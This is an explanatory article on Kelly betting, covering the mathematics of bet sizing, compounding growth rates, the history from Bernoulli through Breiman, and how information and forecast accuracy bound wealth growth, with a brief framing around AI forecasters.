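# Kelly betting and how fast a better forecaster can compound wealth

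## Repeated bets, compounding and what counts as an edge

Kelly betting is a method for deciding how much money to put on a favourable bet when the winnings will go into the next one. It is named after John L. Kelly Jr., a physicist at Bell Labs, who published the mathematics in 1956 in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*. Edward Thorp, the mathematician who worked out card counting at blackjack, used the method in casinos and later in the stock market, as he recounts in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market* (2006). Kelly's mathematics gives the stake at which wealth grows fastest. It also gives that maximum growth rate, which depends on the odds and the quality of the bettor's forecasts.

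The ceiling bears on how fast a person, trading firm or AI system that predicted events better than everyone else could become rich enough to be a strategic rival to large companies or even states. One argument about AI risk depends on the answer, and recent AI forecasters have made the question less hypothetical. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that several AI systems had probably matched superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting world events. The same month, in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander described meeting a startup founder who said their AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an exchange for contracts on future events. When Alexander asked whether the AI could multiply the money by the same factor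 again, the founder said no, because it had already taken the easy money.

### Odds, prices and edge

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and a counterparty who thinks it is fair offers even money. Odds are the profit on a winning bet per unit staked. Even money means odds of 1 to 1, so a $1 bet on heads either returns $2 (the stake plus $1 of profit) or loses the stake.

At those odds a bettor breaks even if heads comes up half the time. This break-even probability is the market-implied probability, q, and at odds of b to 1 it equals 1/(b + 1). On an exchange, the even-money bet becomes a contract that costs 50 cents and pays $1 if the coin lands heads, so q is the price in dollars. Under the rule Crosier (2026) gives for such contracts on Kalshi in *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature*, a trader buys when the price is below their own probability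 and sells when it is above.

Bookmakers set odds in their own favour. In an example from *Against the Odds*, a textbook chapter on the mathematics of gambling, a bookmaker who puts the chance of a win at one in five offers 3.5 to 1 instead of the fair 4 to 1. This raises the bettor's break-even probability from 20% to about 22%. Exchange fees also raise it.

The edge is the expected profit per unit staked at the odds on offer. For the coin, it is 0.6 × $1 − 0.4 × $1, or 20 cents per dollar staked. If a contract costs q and the true probability is p, a dollar buys 1/q contracts worth p each on average, so the edge is p/q − 1. For the coin, that is 0.6/0.5 − 1, again 0.2.

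A forecaster who correctly rates heads at 60% has no edge if the contract already costs 60 cents. To profit reliably, the forecaster must be more accurate than the price, which is hard. Crosier found that Kalshi's prices for next-day high temperatures in seven American cities had an error about 10% lower than that of the best single public weather forecast.

The p in the formula is the coin's real probability, whatever the bettor believes it to be. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) gives the case of a forecaster who believes 90% when the truth is 60% and the price is 50%. This forecaster is further from the truth than the market is, but still makes 20 cents on the dollar, on average, from a single bet of fixed size, because the bet is on the correct side of the price. The forecaster's mistaken belief in an edge of 80 cents does harm when they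 use it to decide how much to stake.

### Average wealth and typical wealth

*The Kelly Criterion*, by Ben Lynn, uses this same coin and gives the bettor $100 and time for 300 tosses. A flat stake of $1 per toss gives an expected profit of 300 × $0.20, or $60. Going bust would take 100 more tails than heads, which practically never happens. Gains from flat bets add up, and over many tosses the profit per toss settles near its average, so expected profit is a sound guide as long as the bettor doesn't reinvest the winnings. Kelly imagined a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest what he wins, and concluded that he should take the bet with the highest expected profit every week.

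Sixty dollars is a poor return on a coin this good, though, and the obvious improvement is to bet the winnings too. Each bet then multiplies the bettor's wealth instead of adding to it, and the average starts to be misleading.

Each dollar staked adds 20 cents to expected wealth, so, as Thorp shows, a bettor who wants the highest expected wealth should stake every dollar on every toss. Expected wealth then grows by 20% a toss and reaches $3,834 after 20 tosses. But a single tail loses everything. To have any money left, a bettor must throw 20 heads in a row, which has a chance of about 1 in 27,000 and leaves about $105 million. The $3,834 is that fortune averaged over some 27,000 bettors, the rest of whom have nothing. Although every bet is favorable, Breiman, in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games*, describes the result of staking everything as "almost certain bankruptcy".

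Repeated bets with a positive average gain can shrink a player's wealth even when no single loss wipes out the stake. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (Peters and Gell-Mann, 2014) describes a fair coin toss that raises wealth by 50% on heads and cuts it by 40% on tails, with the player staking their whole wealth each time. The average gain is 5% a toss. Yet one head and one tail, in either order, multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a player with equal numbers of each loses 10% of their wealth for every two tosses. After 100 tosses, average wealth is about 130 times the starting sum, while typical wealth is about 0.5% of it. The average is so high because a few runs with many more heads than tails produce very large gains.

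Tijms (2022), in *The Kelly Model for gambling and investing*, takes a dollar example from a book by John Allen Paulos about the dot-com boom. An investor starts with $10,000. Each week for a year, he puts all his money into a newly listed company on Monday and sells on Friday, with equal chances of gaining 80% or losing 60%. The average return is 10% a week, which compounds to an expected $1.4 million, but the typical investor ends with $1.95. When Tijms simulated the year 100,000 times, only about 6% of the runs finished above $10,000.

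"Typical" here means the median, with as many runs above it as below. For a long series of bets, this is the wealth of somebody who wins about as often as the probabilities imply. A lone bettor gets only one run, but the average is still the correct figure for a large group of bettors who pool their money, as Peters and Gell-Mann acknowledge.

The coins are still good bets, and the losses come from staking everything on each toss. Lynn complains that popular accounts of the 50%-up, 40%-down coin leave this assumption to the fine print. Lynn calculates that a player who bets a quarter of current wealth on each toss of that coin can expect to be about 500 times richer after 1,000 tosses.

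The same remedy works for the 60% coin. Suppose the bettor stakes a fixed share of current wealth, say a tenth, on each toss. The stake shrinks after losses and grows after wins, and no run of tails can bring wealth to zero if money is finely divisible. Each head multiplies wealth by 1.1 and each tail by 0.9. A typical run of 300 tosses has 180 heads and 120 tails, which turns $100 into about $9,100. Betting a flat $10 on each toss starts with the same stake but typically ends with $700. The other $8,400 comes from compounding.

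| Stake on each toss, starting from $100 | Average wealth after 300 tosses | Typical wealth after 300 tosses |
|---|---|---|
| A flat $1 | $160 | $160 |
| A tenth of current wealth | $38,000 | $9,100 |
| Half of current wealth | $260 trillion | less than one cent |
| Everything | 5.7 × 10²⁵ dollars | nothing |

Average wealth rises with each row of the table, but typical wealth rises and then collapses. The third row shows that betting a fixed share of wealth does not prevent this collapse if the share is too large.

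### Growth rate and doubling time

To compare stakes without working through 300 multiplications, one needs a quantity that adds up from bet to bet. Wealth itself does not, once the winnings go back in, but its logarithm does, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. If r₁ is the factor by which the first bet multiplies wealth, r₂ the factor for the second, and so on, then after N bets

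ln(final wealth / starting wealth) = ln r₁ + ln r₂ + … + ln r_N

where ln is the natural logarithm. Denain and Steinhardt, in *Kelly Betting*, their notes for a forecasting course, give the practical reason for the step: mathematicians understand the long-run behaviour of sums of random quantities much better than that of products. Divide the sum by N, and the law of large numbers takes over. The average of many independent results settles on its expected value.

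Economists since Daniel Bernoulli in the eighteenth century have also used the logarithm of wealth to model how much satisfaction money brings. Kelly wrote that he used the logarithm because it "is additive in repeated bets", and that his reason had nothing to do with the value a gambler places on money.

The growth rate, g, is the average change in the natural logarithm of wealth, per bet or per year. For the bettor who stakes a tenth of wealth on the 60% coin,

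g = 0.6 × ln 1.1 + 0.4 × ln 0.9 = 0.057186 − 0.042144 = 0.015042, or about 0.0150 per toss.

When g is small it is nearly the same as a percentage, so typical growth is about 1.5% a toss. Average wealth grows faster, at 2% a toss (a tenth of wealth times an edge of 0.2). The difference of half a percentage point comes from fluctuation, because a 10% loss lowers the logarithm of wealth more than a 10% gain raises it. A win followed by a loss leaves the bettor with 99% of the original sum. A bettor who stakes everything has nothing left after one loss, and since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, no number of wins can offset it.

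Wealth doubles when its natural logarithm rises by ln 2, or 0.693, so the doubling time is 0.693 divided by g. For this bettor, that is 0.693 / 0.0150, or about 46 tosses. (Kelly used logarithms to base 2, in which a growth rate of 1 means doubling at every bet. His figures are the natural-logarithm ones divided by 0.693.) The doubling time describes a typical run, and a particular bettor may do better or worse. After 46 tosses, roughly one bettor in six still has less than the starting sum.

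A small edge doubles money slowly. Thorp gives the example of a coin that lands heads 53% of the time, an edge of 6 cents on the dollar. With bets sized for the fastest possible growth, the growth rate is 0.0018 per toss and money doubles in about 385 tosses. That takes more than a year at one bet a day, or about six and a half hours at one a minute.

The same conversion can be applied to the Kalshi founder's story. Going from $35 to $2 million in seven months takes just under 16 doublings, or about one every two weeks. Another seven months at that rate would have ended above $100 billion, which the founder did not expect. So the growth rate he reported applies to a small stake in a market that still has easy bets, and can't simply be extrapolated.

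The edge alone doesn't determine the growth rate either. Lynn compares the 60% coin with a loaded die that shows a six 20% of the time, at odds of 5 to 1. A dollar bet on the six has an expected profit of 0.2 × $5 − 0.8 × $1, or 20 cents, the same edge as the coin. If the bettor again stakes a tenth of wealth on every roll, a win multiplies wealth by 1.5 and a loss by 0.9, so the growth rate is 0.2 × ln 1.5 + 0.8 × ln 0.9, or about −0.003. The die bettor's wealth slowly shrinks toward zero, even though the same edge and stake doubled the coin bettor's money every 46 tosses.

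## The Kelly rule for sizing a bet

For the coin and the die alike, a little calculus gives the stake at which wealth grows fastest.

### Deriving the rule

Suppose a bet wins with probability p at odds of b to 1, and the bettor stakes a share f of current wealth. A win multiplies wealth by 1 + bf and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f, so the growth rate is

g(f) = p ln(1 + bf) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

Its derivative shows what a slightly larger stake does to growth:

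g′(f) = pb/(1 + bf) − (1 − p)/(1 − f)

The first term is the growth that a larger stake adds through wins, and the second is the growth it removes through losses. At f = 0 the difference is pb − (1 − p), which is the edge, so anyone with an edge gains by staking something. As f rises, the first term shrinks, while the second grows without limit as f approaches 1. The two are therefore equal at exactly one stake, where growth is highest. Setting them equal and clearing the fractions gives

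pb(1 − f) = (1 − p)(1 + bf)

pb − (1 − p) = bf

f* = p − (1 − p)/b

This f* is the Kelly fraction. It equals the edge, pb − (1 − p), divided by the odds, b. Ziemba and MacLean write this as "edge/odds" in *Using the Kelly Criterion for Investing* (2011). If f* is zero or negative, it is best not to bet.

For the 60% coin at even money, f* = 0.6 − 0.4/1, or 20% of wealth. The growth rate is 0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 = 0.0201 per toss, so money doubles in about 34 tosses, compared with 46 at a stake of a tenth. For the die, f* = 0.2 − 0.8/5, or 4%, so a tenth was two and a half times the correct stake. At 4%, the die bettor's wealth does grow, but it takes about 182 rolls to double. The die's edge comes from occasional large wins, so the bettor has to stake little enough to survive the long losing runs between them.

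On an exchange, a contract that costs q and pays $1 has odds of (1 − q)/q to 1, and the rule becomes

f* = (p − q)/(1 − q)

A forecaster who correctly puts an event at 95% when the contract costs 90 cents should stake half their wealth. If the probability is 10% and the price is 5 cents, the gap is still five points and the edge is far larger (an expected return of 100%, compared with about 6%), but the Kelly fraction is only about 5% of wealth.

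Some bets lose only part of the stake. If a bet gains *b* or loses *a* per unit staked, Thorp shows that the Kelly fraction is the edge divided by *a* × *b*. In *On Kelly Betting*, Hsieh and Barmish (2017) use a gamble with a 95% chance of gaining 15% and a 5% chance of losing 95%. Its edge is 9.5 cents per dollar, so *f\** = 0.095/(0.95 × 0.15), or two-thirds of wealth, and *g* is 0.040. A common shortcut divides the edge by the variance of the return instead. Here it gives 165% of wealth. A bettor who cannot borrow would cut that to 100%, where *g* is −0.017. The shortcut is accurate when edges are small, and it is also used in the theory of financial markets.

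### The growth curve

The table shows what different stakes do on the 60% coin.

| Share of wealth staked | Growth rate per toss | Doubling time | Typical wealth after 300 tosses, from $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0088 | 79 tosses | $1,400 |
| 10% | 0.0150 | 46 tosses | $9,100 |
| 20% | 0.0201 | 34 tosses | $42,000 |
| 30% | 0.0147 | 47 tosses | $8,300 |
| 39% | −0.0001 | never | $96 |
| 50% | −0.0340 | never | less than one cent |

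The growth curve is nearly flat at the top, so staking 15% or 25% instead of 20% still gives about 93% of the maximum growth rate. Growth falls faster as the stake moves further from 20%, and it reaches zero at a stake of about 38.9%. For small edges at even money, growth reaches zero very close to twice the Kelly fraction. On Thorp's 53% coin, the Kelly fraction is 6% and growth reaches zero at just under 12%.

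Past this critical fraction, wealth tends to zero. Breiman credits the mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage with noticing it. If a bettor stakes exactly the critical fraction, their wealth swings ever more widely, rising arbitrarily high and falling arbitrarily close to zero if play goes on long enough. Thorp corrects an author who had supposed that it would settle back at the starting sum.

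The 10% and 30% stakes give almost the same growth, but the 30% bettor's wealth swings much more. Likewise, for any stake between the Kelly fraction and the point where growth falls to zero, some smaller stake gives equal growth with smaller losses. Somebody who wants growth therefore has no reason to exceed the Kelly fraction. Many bettors deliberately stay below it (fractional Kelly) because they do not fully trust their estimate of p.

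### Confidence and losing streaks

Tepelyan and Lam (2026) point out in *Efficient Multivariate Kelly Optimization Reveals Sigmoidal Scaling Laws* that the Kelly fraction is always below the probability of winning and falls to zero when the price already matches the forecast. The fraction is therefore not a measure of confidence.

Kelly's paper states the rule differently, but it leads to the same bet. When the bookmaker takes no cut, the gambler spreads all their money over the possible outcomes in proportion to each outcome's probability and "ignores the posted odds". On the 60% coin, that means betting 60% of wealth on heads and 40% on tails. At even money, 40% on each side cancels out whichever way the coin lands, leaving a net bet of 20% on heads, which matches the formula. The net bet still depends on the odds, because they determine how much of the two bets cancels.

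When the bookmaker does take a cut, the cancelling bets cost money and the gambler should hold some cash instead. Oddly, Kelly's solution for this case can include a bet that loses money on average. Suppose that in a three-horse race, horse A has a 60% chance at even money, B a 30% chance at 2 to 1, and C a 10% chance at 4 to 1. Only A is a good bet on its own, and B loses an average of 10 cents per dollar staked. The stakes that maximise growth are 30% of wealth on A and 10% on B. The bet on B works as insurance because it pays out in three-quarters of the races that A loses, which lets the gambler put more on A. Adding it raises growth per race to 0.0267, from 0.0201 with the best stake on A alone.

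Kelly betting is also the reverse of doubling up after losses. Under that old casino system, a player with $100 might start with a $1 bet on heads and double the stake after each tail, so that the next head wins back everything plus a dollar. Six tails in a row cost $63, and the player can't cover the next bet of $64. A Kelly bettor starts much higher, at $20, but the stake rises and falls with the bankroll. After six tails, the bettor has $26 left and stakes about $5. In a 1994 field test of a sports-betting system, Thorp's bets ranged from a few hundred dollars to several thousand and increased as the bankroll grew.

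### Several bets at once

A forecaster with opinions on many events will usually have several bets open at once. For two independent even-money bets, each with an edge of m, Thorp's formula puts the best stake on each at m/(1 + m²). For two 60% coins tossed together, that is 19.2% of wealth each, slightly below the 20% for one coin alone because both may lose together. The reduction hardly matters when the edges are small. *Optimal Parlay Wagering and Whitrow Asymptotics* (2026) derives the same two-bet formula and shows that each stake shrinks by roughly its own edge times the square of the other. With two edges of 6 cents, each stake would fall from 6% to 5.98%.

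This bettor has a total of 38.5% of their wealth at risk. Betting that much on a single coin would leave almost no growth, but splitting it across two independent coins gives nearly twice the growth of the best bet on one coin. Thorp's formula for correlated coins shows that this gain depends on the coins not losing together too often.

| Correlation between two 60% coins | Chance that both lose | Best stake on each | Growth rate per round | Doubling time |
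|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.67 (the lowest possible) | 0% | 50% | 0.139 | 5 rounds |
| 0 | 16% | 19.2% | 0.0395 | 18 rounds |
| 0.5 | 28% | 13.2% | 0.0266 | 26 rounds |
| 1 | 40% | 10% | 0.0201 | 34 rounds |

In the bottom row, the coins always land the same way, so they act as one coin and the two bets together should total 20% of the bankroll. A bettor who stakes 20% on each has effectively staked 40% on one coin. That is past the point where growth falls to zero, so the bettor slowly loses money even though both bets are favorable. Contracts on a candidate winning the presidency and winning a swing state come close to this case. Blackjack hands at the same table, with an estimated correlation of 0.5, fall between this case and independent bets.

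The top row illustrates the principle behind hedging. The coins never lose together, so the bettor can safely stake everything. One round in five doubles the bettor's money, and the others leave it unchanged.

With more than two bets, the growth rate is still the average logarithm of wealth over every combination of results. The best stakes maximise it, but there is generally no formula for them. N bets that each win or lose have 2^N combinations, and Tepelyan and Lam put the limit of direct calculation at about 24 bets. Their method handles hundreds, provided the bets are independent. If the bets are dependent, a forecaster needs the probability of every combination to find the exact best stakes. As Thorp notes, knowing the chance of each event and the correlations between them is not enough.

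All the stakes also have to come out of the same wealth, so if every bet could lose at once, they must add up to less than 100% of it. This limits how much additional bets can raise the growth rate. However many 60% coins the bettor finds, average wealth cannot rise by more than 20% a round without borrowing, so the growth rate cannot exceed ln 1.2, or 0.182. At that rate, wealth doubles in just under four rounds. Tepelyan and Lam derive the same kind of ceiling by assuming that the best bet's expected return is guaranteed. To grow wealth faster, a bettor needs larger edges, quicker rounds or borrowed money.

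### From Bernoulli's logarithm to Breiman's theorems

Bernoulli introduced the logarithm of wealth in 1738 to explain why nobody would pay much to play a game with infinite expected winnings, in which the prize doubles each time a coin fails to land heads. As Ziemba and MacLean recount it, he proposed that the value of an extra unit of money is inversely proportional to the wealth a person already has, which makes the value of wealth its logarithm.

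Kelly derived the same quantity from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, and showed that a gambler's best growth rate can equal the rate at which a noisy wire carries information. He called an early draft "Information Theory and Gambling", but AT&T executives rejected the title, according to a 2005 *American Scientist* review of William Poundstone's book *Fortune's Formula*. Economists did not notice the paper. Shannon showed it to Thorp in 1960, and Thorp passed the rule on to gamblers two years later in *Beat the Dealer*. Henry Latané independently brought the same criterion into finance.

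Kelly proved less than his rule's later reputation suggests. He compared gamblers who always stake the same share of their money in the same situation, and showed that the one who uses the Kelly fraction eventually gets ahead of any other and stays ahead. He left open whether a gambler could do better by varying the share with the date or past results.

Breiman proved in 1961 how Kelly betting compares with other strategies in a favourable game that can be repeated indefinitely. He assumed independent plays, known probabilities, a finite number of possible outcomes and infinitely divisible money. If the expected growth that a rival strategy gives up, added up over all bets, increases without limit, then with probability 1 the ratio of the Kelly bettor's wealth to the rival's also increases without limit. This happens to a rival who always stakes 10% on the 60% coin, giving up 0.0051 a toss.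 A rival who switches to 20% after 100 tosses gives up only 0.51 in all and typically stays behind by a fixed factor of about 1.7.

Breiman's other main result is about time. As a wealth goal becomes more distant, the expected number of bets needed to reach it is smallest under Kelly betting. A rival's extra time approaches the total growth given up divided by the Kelly growth rate. For the bettor who switched after 100 tosses, that is 0.51/0.0201, or about 25 tosses. (The proof needs one more condition, which the 60% coin meets: the logarithms of the factors by which bets multiply wealth must not all be whole multiples of one number.)

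For a nearer goal, Kelly betting may be slower than some other strategy, but never by more than a fixed number of bets, however large the goal. Breiman could not find the quickest strategy for a given goal, but he conjectured that a bettor would reach it fastest by betting the Kelly fraction until wealth passes some threshold, then staking just enough for one win to reach the goal.

Finkelstein and Whitley (1981), in *Optimal strategies for repeated games*, later dropped the limit on the kinds of outcome and showed that after any number of bets, the expected ratio of a rival's fortune to the Kelly bettor's is at most 1. After one toss of the 60% coin, for example, a rival who staked everything has either 2/1.2 times as much as the Kelly bettor or nothing, and the ratio averages exactly 1. Algoet and Cover (1988), in *Asymptotic Optimality and Asymptotic Equipartition Properties of Log-Optimum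 Investment*, allowed returns to depend on the past in any way. They showed that an investor who maximises the expected logarithm of wealth each period, using whatever is known at the time, cannot keep falling behind a rival by a factor that grows exponentially. A forecaster needs this version because real odds and edges change from one bet to the next.

None of these theorems gives a time by which the Kelly bettor will be ahead. On the 60% coin, the 20% stake is ahead of the 10% stake after 300 tosses in about 81% of runs. Getting ahead takes far longer when the edge is small. Thorp calculates that on a coin that lands heads 51% of the time, where the Kelly fraction is 2%, the Kelly bettor's expected lead over someone staking 1% is only half a standard deviation after 10,000 tosses. The Kelly bettor still has roughly a 31% chance of being behind at that point, which would take 27 years to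 reach at one bet a day.

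## How much growth a better forecast can buy

A bettor who knows that a coin lands heads 60% of the time can grow their money at a rate of at most 0.0201 per toss at even money, whatever they stake. Faster growth requires some advance information about how each toss will land. In his 1956 paper, Kelly calculated how much such information can raise the growth rate.

### The private wire

Kelly imagined a gambler who receives the results of baseball games over a private wire while bookmakers are still taking bets at the old odds. According to *Information Theory and Networks Lecture 17* (Tune, 2013), real racing rackets, most of them controlled by the mob, used AT&T's lines to send results from the East Coast to the West Coast, where betting sometimes stayed open until the results arrived.

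Kelly imagines a gambler who learns the results of games between two equally good teams over a private wire, while he can still bet at even money. If the wire is never wrong, the gambler bets all his money on every game and has 2^N times his starting sum after N games. Kelly remarks that at one game a week, this is an investment paying 100% interest a week, compounded weekly.

If noise on the line corrupts some messages, so that only 60% name the right winner, the gambler is in the same position as with the 60% coin, and the highest growth rate is again 0.0201. Kelly noticed that this number is also the rate at which the noisy line transmits information, as defined in Shannon's theory.

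Shannon measured uncertainty about an outcome by its entropy, H, which is the sum of −p ln p over all the possible outcomes. A fair coin has an entropy of 0.693, a 60–40 chance has 0.673, and a certainty has zero. The noisy message therefore lowers the gambler's uncertainty about the game from 0.693 to 0.673. The average reduction is the mutual information, I, between the signal and the outcome, and at fair odds it equals the highest possible growth rate:

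g = H(outcome) − H(outcome given the signal) = I(outcome; signal)

The same holds for any number of outcomes. At fair odds, a dollar bet on an outcome with probability p(x) returns 1/p(x) dollars if that outcome happens. A gambler who sees signal y and bets a share b(x|y) of their wealth on each outcome x therefore multiplies their wealth by b(x|y)/p(x) when x happens. The average logarithm of this multiple is highest when the shares equal the probabilities given the signal, p(x|y). That maximum is the average of ln[p(x|y)/p(x)], which is the mutual information between the signal and the outcome.

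If eight equally good horses run in each race at odds of 7 to 1, a gambler with a reliable tip about which four include the winner can split all their money equally over those four. The quarter bet on the winner returns eight times its size, so the gambler's wealth doubles every race. The tip provides one bit of information because it halves the number of equally likely outcomes, and at fair odds each bit lets the gambler double their wealth once.

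The signal can also be the gambler's own memory. In one of Tune's examples, a dealer turns over a deck of 26 red and 26 black cards and offers even money on the colour of each. The gambler keeps count and splits the bankroll between the colours in proportion to the cards left. With 20 red and 10 black remaining, the gambler bets two-thirds on red and one-third on black. This gambler ends the deck with 9.08 times the starting sum, whatever the order of the cards, because the shares bet on the winning colours always multiply to one over the number of possible colour orders (about 496 trillion) and the payouts always multiply to 2⁵².

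### Forecaster against market

Most forecasters have no wire, only an opinion that differs from the price. Let the true probability of an event be p, the market-implied probability q and the forecaster's probability s. If the forecaster bets the full Kelly fraction for s, their wealth changes by a factor of s/q when the event happens and (1 − s)/(1 − q) when it doesn't, as Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) work out in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*. The growth rate is therefore

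g = p ln(s/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − s)/(1 − q)]

Since ln(s/q) = ln(p/q) − ln(p/s), and likewise for the second term, this splits into two parts:

g = {p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]} − {p ln(p/s) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − s)]}

Each part is a relative entropy, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. In short,

g = D(truth||market) − D(truth||forecaster)

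*Beating the market with a bad predictive model* (Hubáček and Šír, 2020) gives the same formula for bets with any number of outcomes, provided the bookmaker takes no cut.

The first term is the growth rate of someone who knew the true probabilities, and it depends only on how wrong the price is. The second is the growth lost to the forecaster's own errors. A forecaster who is as far from the truth as the price is earns nothing, and one who is further away loses money. The forecaster from earlier who believes 90% when the truth is 60% and the price is 50 cents would stake 80% of their wealth. Their growth rate is 0.020 − 0.311 = −0.291, so their wealth halves about every two and a half bets. The second term is infinite for a forecaster who is certain of something that may not happen.

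This forecaster would still make money with small flat bets, but betting full Kelly requires a better forecast than the market's. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that staking a fixed part of the Kelly fraction is the same as betting full Kelly on a weighted average of one's own probability and the price. Here, a quarter of the Kelly stake corresponds to a forecast of 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 50% = 60%, which is the true probability. The overconfident forecaster who bets that stake therefore gets the highest growth rate available, but only by luck, since the right discount depends on the true probability, which is unknown.

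"Closer to the truth" must mean closer in relative entropy, and other measures of accuracy can rank forecasts differently. Gu and colleagues construct an event with three outcomes whose true chances are 10%, 10% and 80%. The prices imply 80%, 10% and 10%, and the forecaster says 64%, 32% and 4%. Both are badly wrong, but the forecaster has the smaller squared error (0.92 against 0.98) and so the better Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy. By the formula, betting full Kelly on this forecast still typically loses 47% of wealth per bet, because the forecaster gave only 4% to the outcome that usually happens, while the price implied 10%. The same forecast would have made an average profit if the bettor had instead bought or sold each contract in proportion to the gap between forecast and price. Gu and colleagues prove that, without trading costs, this rule has a positive expected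 profit whenever the forecaster's expected Brier score beats the market's.

If the price is perfect, the first term is zero and the best a forecaster can do is break even. Kang (2026) tested a possible case in *Information Propagation Across Investor Types*, using 100 Korean shares over 1,231 trading days. The Korean exchange publishes how much foreign, institutional and individual investors buy and sell each day. Kang estimated that signals built from these figures had zero mutual information with the next day's returns, so by Kelly's theorem they add nothing to an investor's growth rate. Other information about the same shares may still raise it. Hubáček and Šír doubt that any price can stay perfect, because traders would then stop looking for errors and the errors would come back.

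Kelly's wire is a special case of the comparison between forecaster and market. The price is the probability without the message, the truth is the probability with it, and the mutual information is the relative entropy between them, averaged over all messages. If the odds were wrong to begin with, the gain from correcting them adds to the gain from the wire. On the 60% coin at even money, knowing the bias raises log wealth by an average of 0.020 per toss. A perfect wire adds another 0.673, for a total of 0.693, which doubles wealth on every toss.

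### Small edges count by their square

The table applies the formula to even-money bets by a forecaster who knows the true probability of winning.

| Probability of winning | Kelly fraction | Growth rate per bet | Bets to double | Bets to turn $1 million into $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 2% | 0.0002 | 3,470 | 69,000 |
| 55% | 10% | 0.0050 | 138 | 2,760 |
| 60% | 20% | 0.0201 | 34 | 686 |
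| 75% | 50% | 0.131 | 5.3 | 106 |
| 90% | 80% | 0.368 | 1.9 | 38 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.693 | 1 | 20 |

When a forecaster's chance of winning an even-money bet rises from 51% to 55%, the edge grows fivefold, from 2 to 10 cents per dollar staked, and the growth rate grows 25-fold. The growth rate rises faster than the edge because a larger edge earns more on each dollar staked and also justifies staking more. With an edge of m, the Kelly stake is a fraction m of wealth, which raises average wealth by a fraction m² per bet. Fluctuations in wealth reduce this by about half, leaving a growth rate of roughly m²/2, so a forecaster whose edge halves needs four times as many bets to achieve the same growth.

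The growth rate is also roughly proportional to the market's squared error minus the forecaster's squared error. Suppose the true probability is 55%, the price is 50 cents and the forecaster believes 51%. The market is off by five points and the forecaster by four, which gives 25 − 16 = 9, compared with 25 for someone who knows the true probability. The forecaster is only one point closer to the truth than the market but gets over a third of the maximum growth rate, doubling their money in about 385 bets instead of 138.

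When the probability p is close to the price q, the growth rate is about (p − q)²/[2q(1 − q)], so the same gap produces faster growth when the price is near zero or one. A bettor who knows that an event priced at 50 cents has a 52% chance can double their money in about 870 bets. If the price is 5 cents and the chance is 7%, doubling takes only about 180 bets.

### The bound for any market

In a horse race, one bet pays and the others lose their whole stake. In a stock market, several shares can rise or fall together, and usually none goes to zero. Barron and Cover (1988), in *A Bound on the Financial Value of Information*, proved that in any such market, side information raises the highest growth rate by at most the mutual information between it and the returns, so each bit adds at most one doubling of wealth.

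Their proof begins with an investor who holds the Kelly portfolio for the wrong probabilities, G, when the true ones are F. If G were true, the average ratio of any rival's wealth to this investor's would be at most 1, a property Finkelstein and Whitley showed for repeated games. Barron and Cover use it to show that when F is true, the investor falls behind the best portfolio by at most D(F||G) per period. An investor without the side information makes this mistake by using the general probabilities when more specific ones exist. The average of D(F||G) over all possible signals is the mutual information.

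In a horse race the gain equals the bound. In other markets it can be smaller, because information is worth money only if it changes what the investor does. Barron and Cover describe a market with cash and one stock, which is equally likely to fall to half or three-quarters of its price. Knowing the outcome in advance provides one bit of information, but it is worth nothing to an investor who cannot sell short, since holding cash is best either way.

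Limits on borrowing and short selling also waste part of a strong signal. Consider a stock that is equally likely to double or to halve. Without information, the best portfolio is half stock and half cash, which grows at 0.059 per period. An investor who always knows the direction holds only stock or only cash, and grows at 0.347. The gain of 0.288 is about 40% of what a bit could be worth. A signal that is right at most two-thirds of the time loses nothing, because the investor never wants to borrow or sell short, and the gain then equals the mutual information exactly. Erkip and Cover (1998) work through a market of this kind in *The Efficiency of Investment Information*. (In his *Selected Papers on Portfolio Theory*, Cover writes that only horse races reach the bound, but the weak signal is an exception.)

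A large amount of data may also contain little information about the outcome. Erkip and Cover consider an adviser who knows something correlated with the result of a race but can send the gambler only a limited number of bits. If the adviser's tip is right 80% of the time in a race between two equally matched horses, then by their theorem the first bits are worth 0.36 of a doubling each, and later bits are worth less.

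The comparison between the true probabilities and the market's also extends to general markets. Barron and Cover cite a result by Móri that the highest growth rate is the relative entropy between the true probabilities and the nearest probabilities under which no asset has an expected gain. For continuous trading, *Objective and subjective entropy measures of portfolio suboptimality* (2026) shows that the growth lost by holding a portfolio other than the best one is also a relative entropy, between the true probabilities and those under which that portfolio would be the best.

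### What limits a perfect predictor

A predictor that was never wrong could turn $1 million into $1.05 trillion in 20 days by staking everything on one even-money bet a day. If each event had a hundred equally likely outcomes and the odds were fair, three bets would turn $1 million into $1 trillion.

Many events offer less than this because the market price already partly predicts the outcome. If events priced at 95 cents happen 95% of the time, a perfect predictor would usually make about 5% on the likely outcome and occasionally multiply its money by 20 on the unlikely one. Its growth rate per event is the entropy of the outcome given the price, 0.199, so it needs about three and a half such events to double its money. At 99 cents, it needs about 12.

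No real predictor could be perfect, since some outcomes are random even given everything anyone could know beforehand. Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom has grown as large as the disks. Measuring the position ten times more precisely would extend the prediction by less than two bounces. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023), Heninger and Aysja Johnson apply the argument to an AI with unlimited intelligence that still obeys the laws of physics. They point out that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle guarantees atomic-scale errors, which no amount of intelligence can remove.

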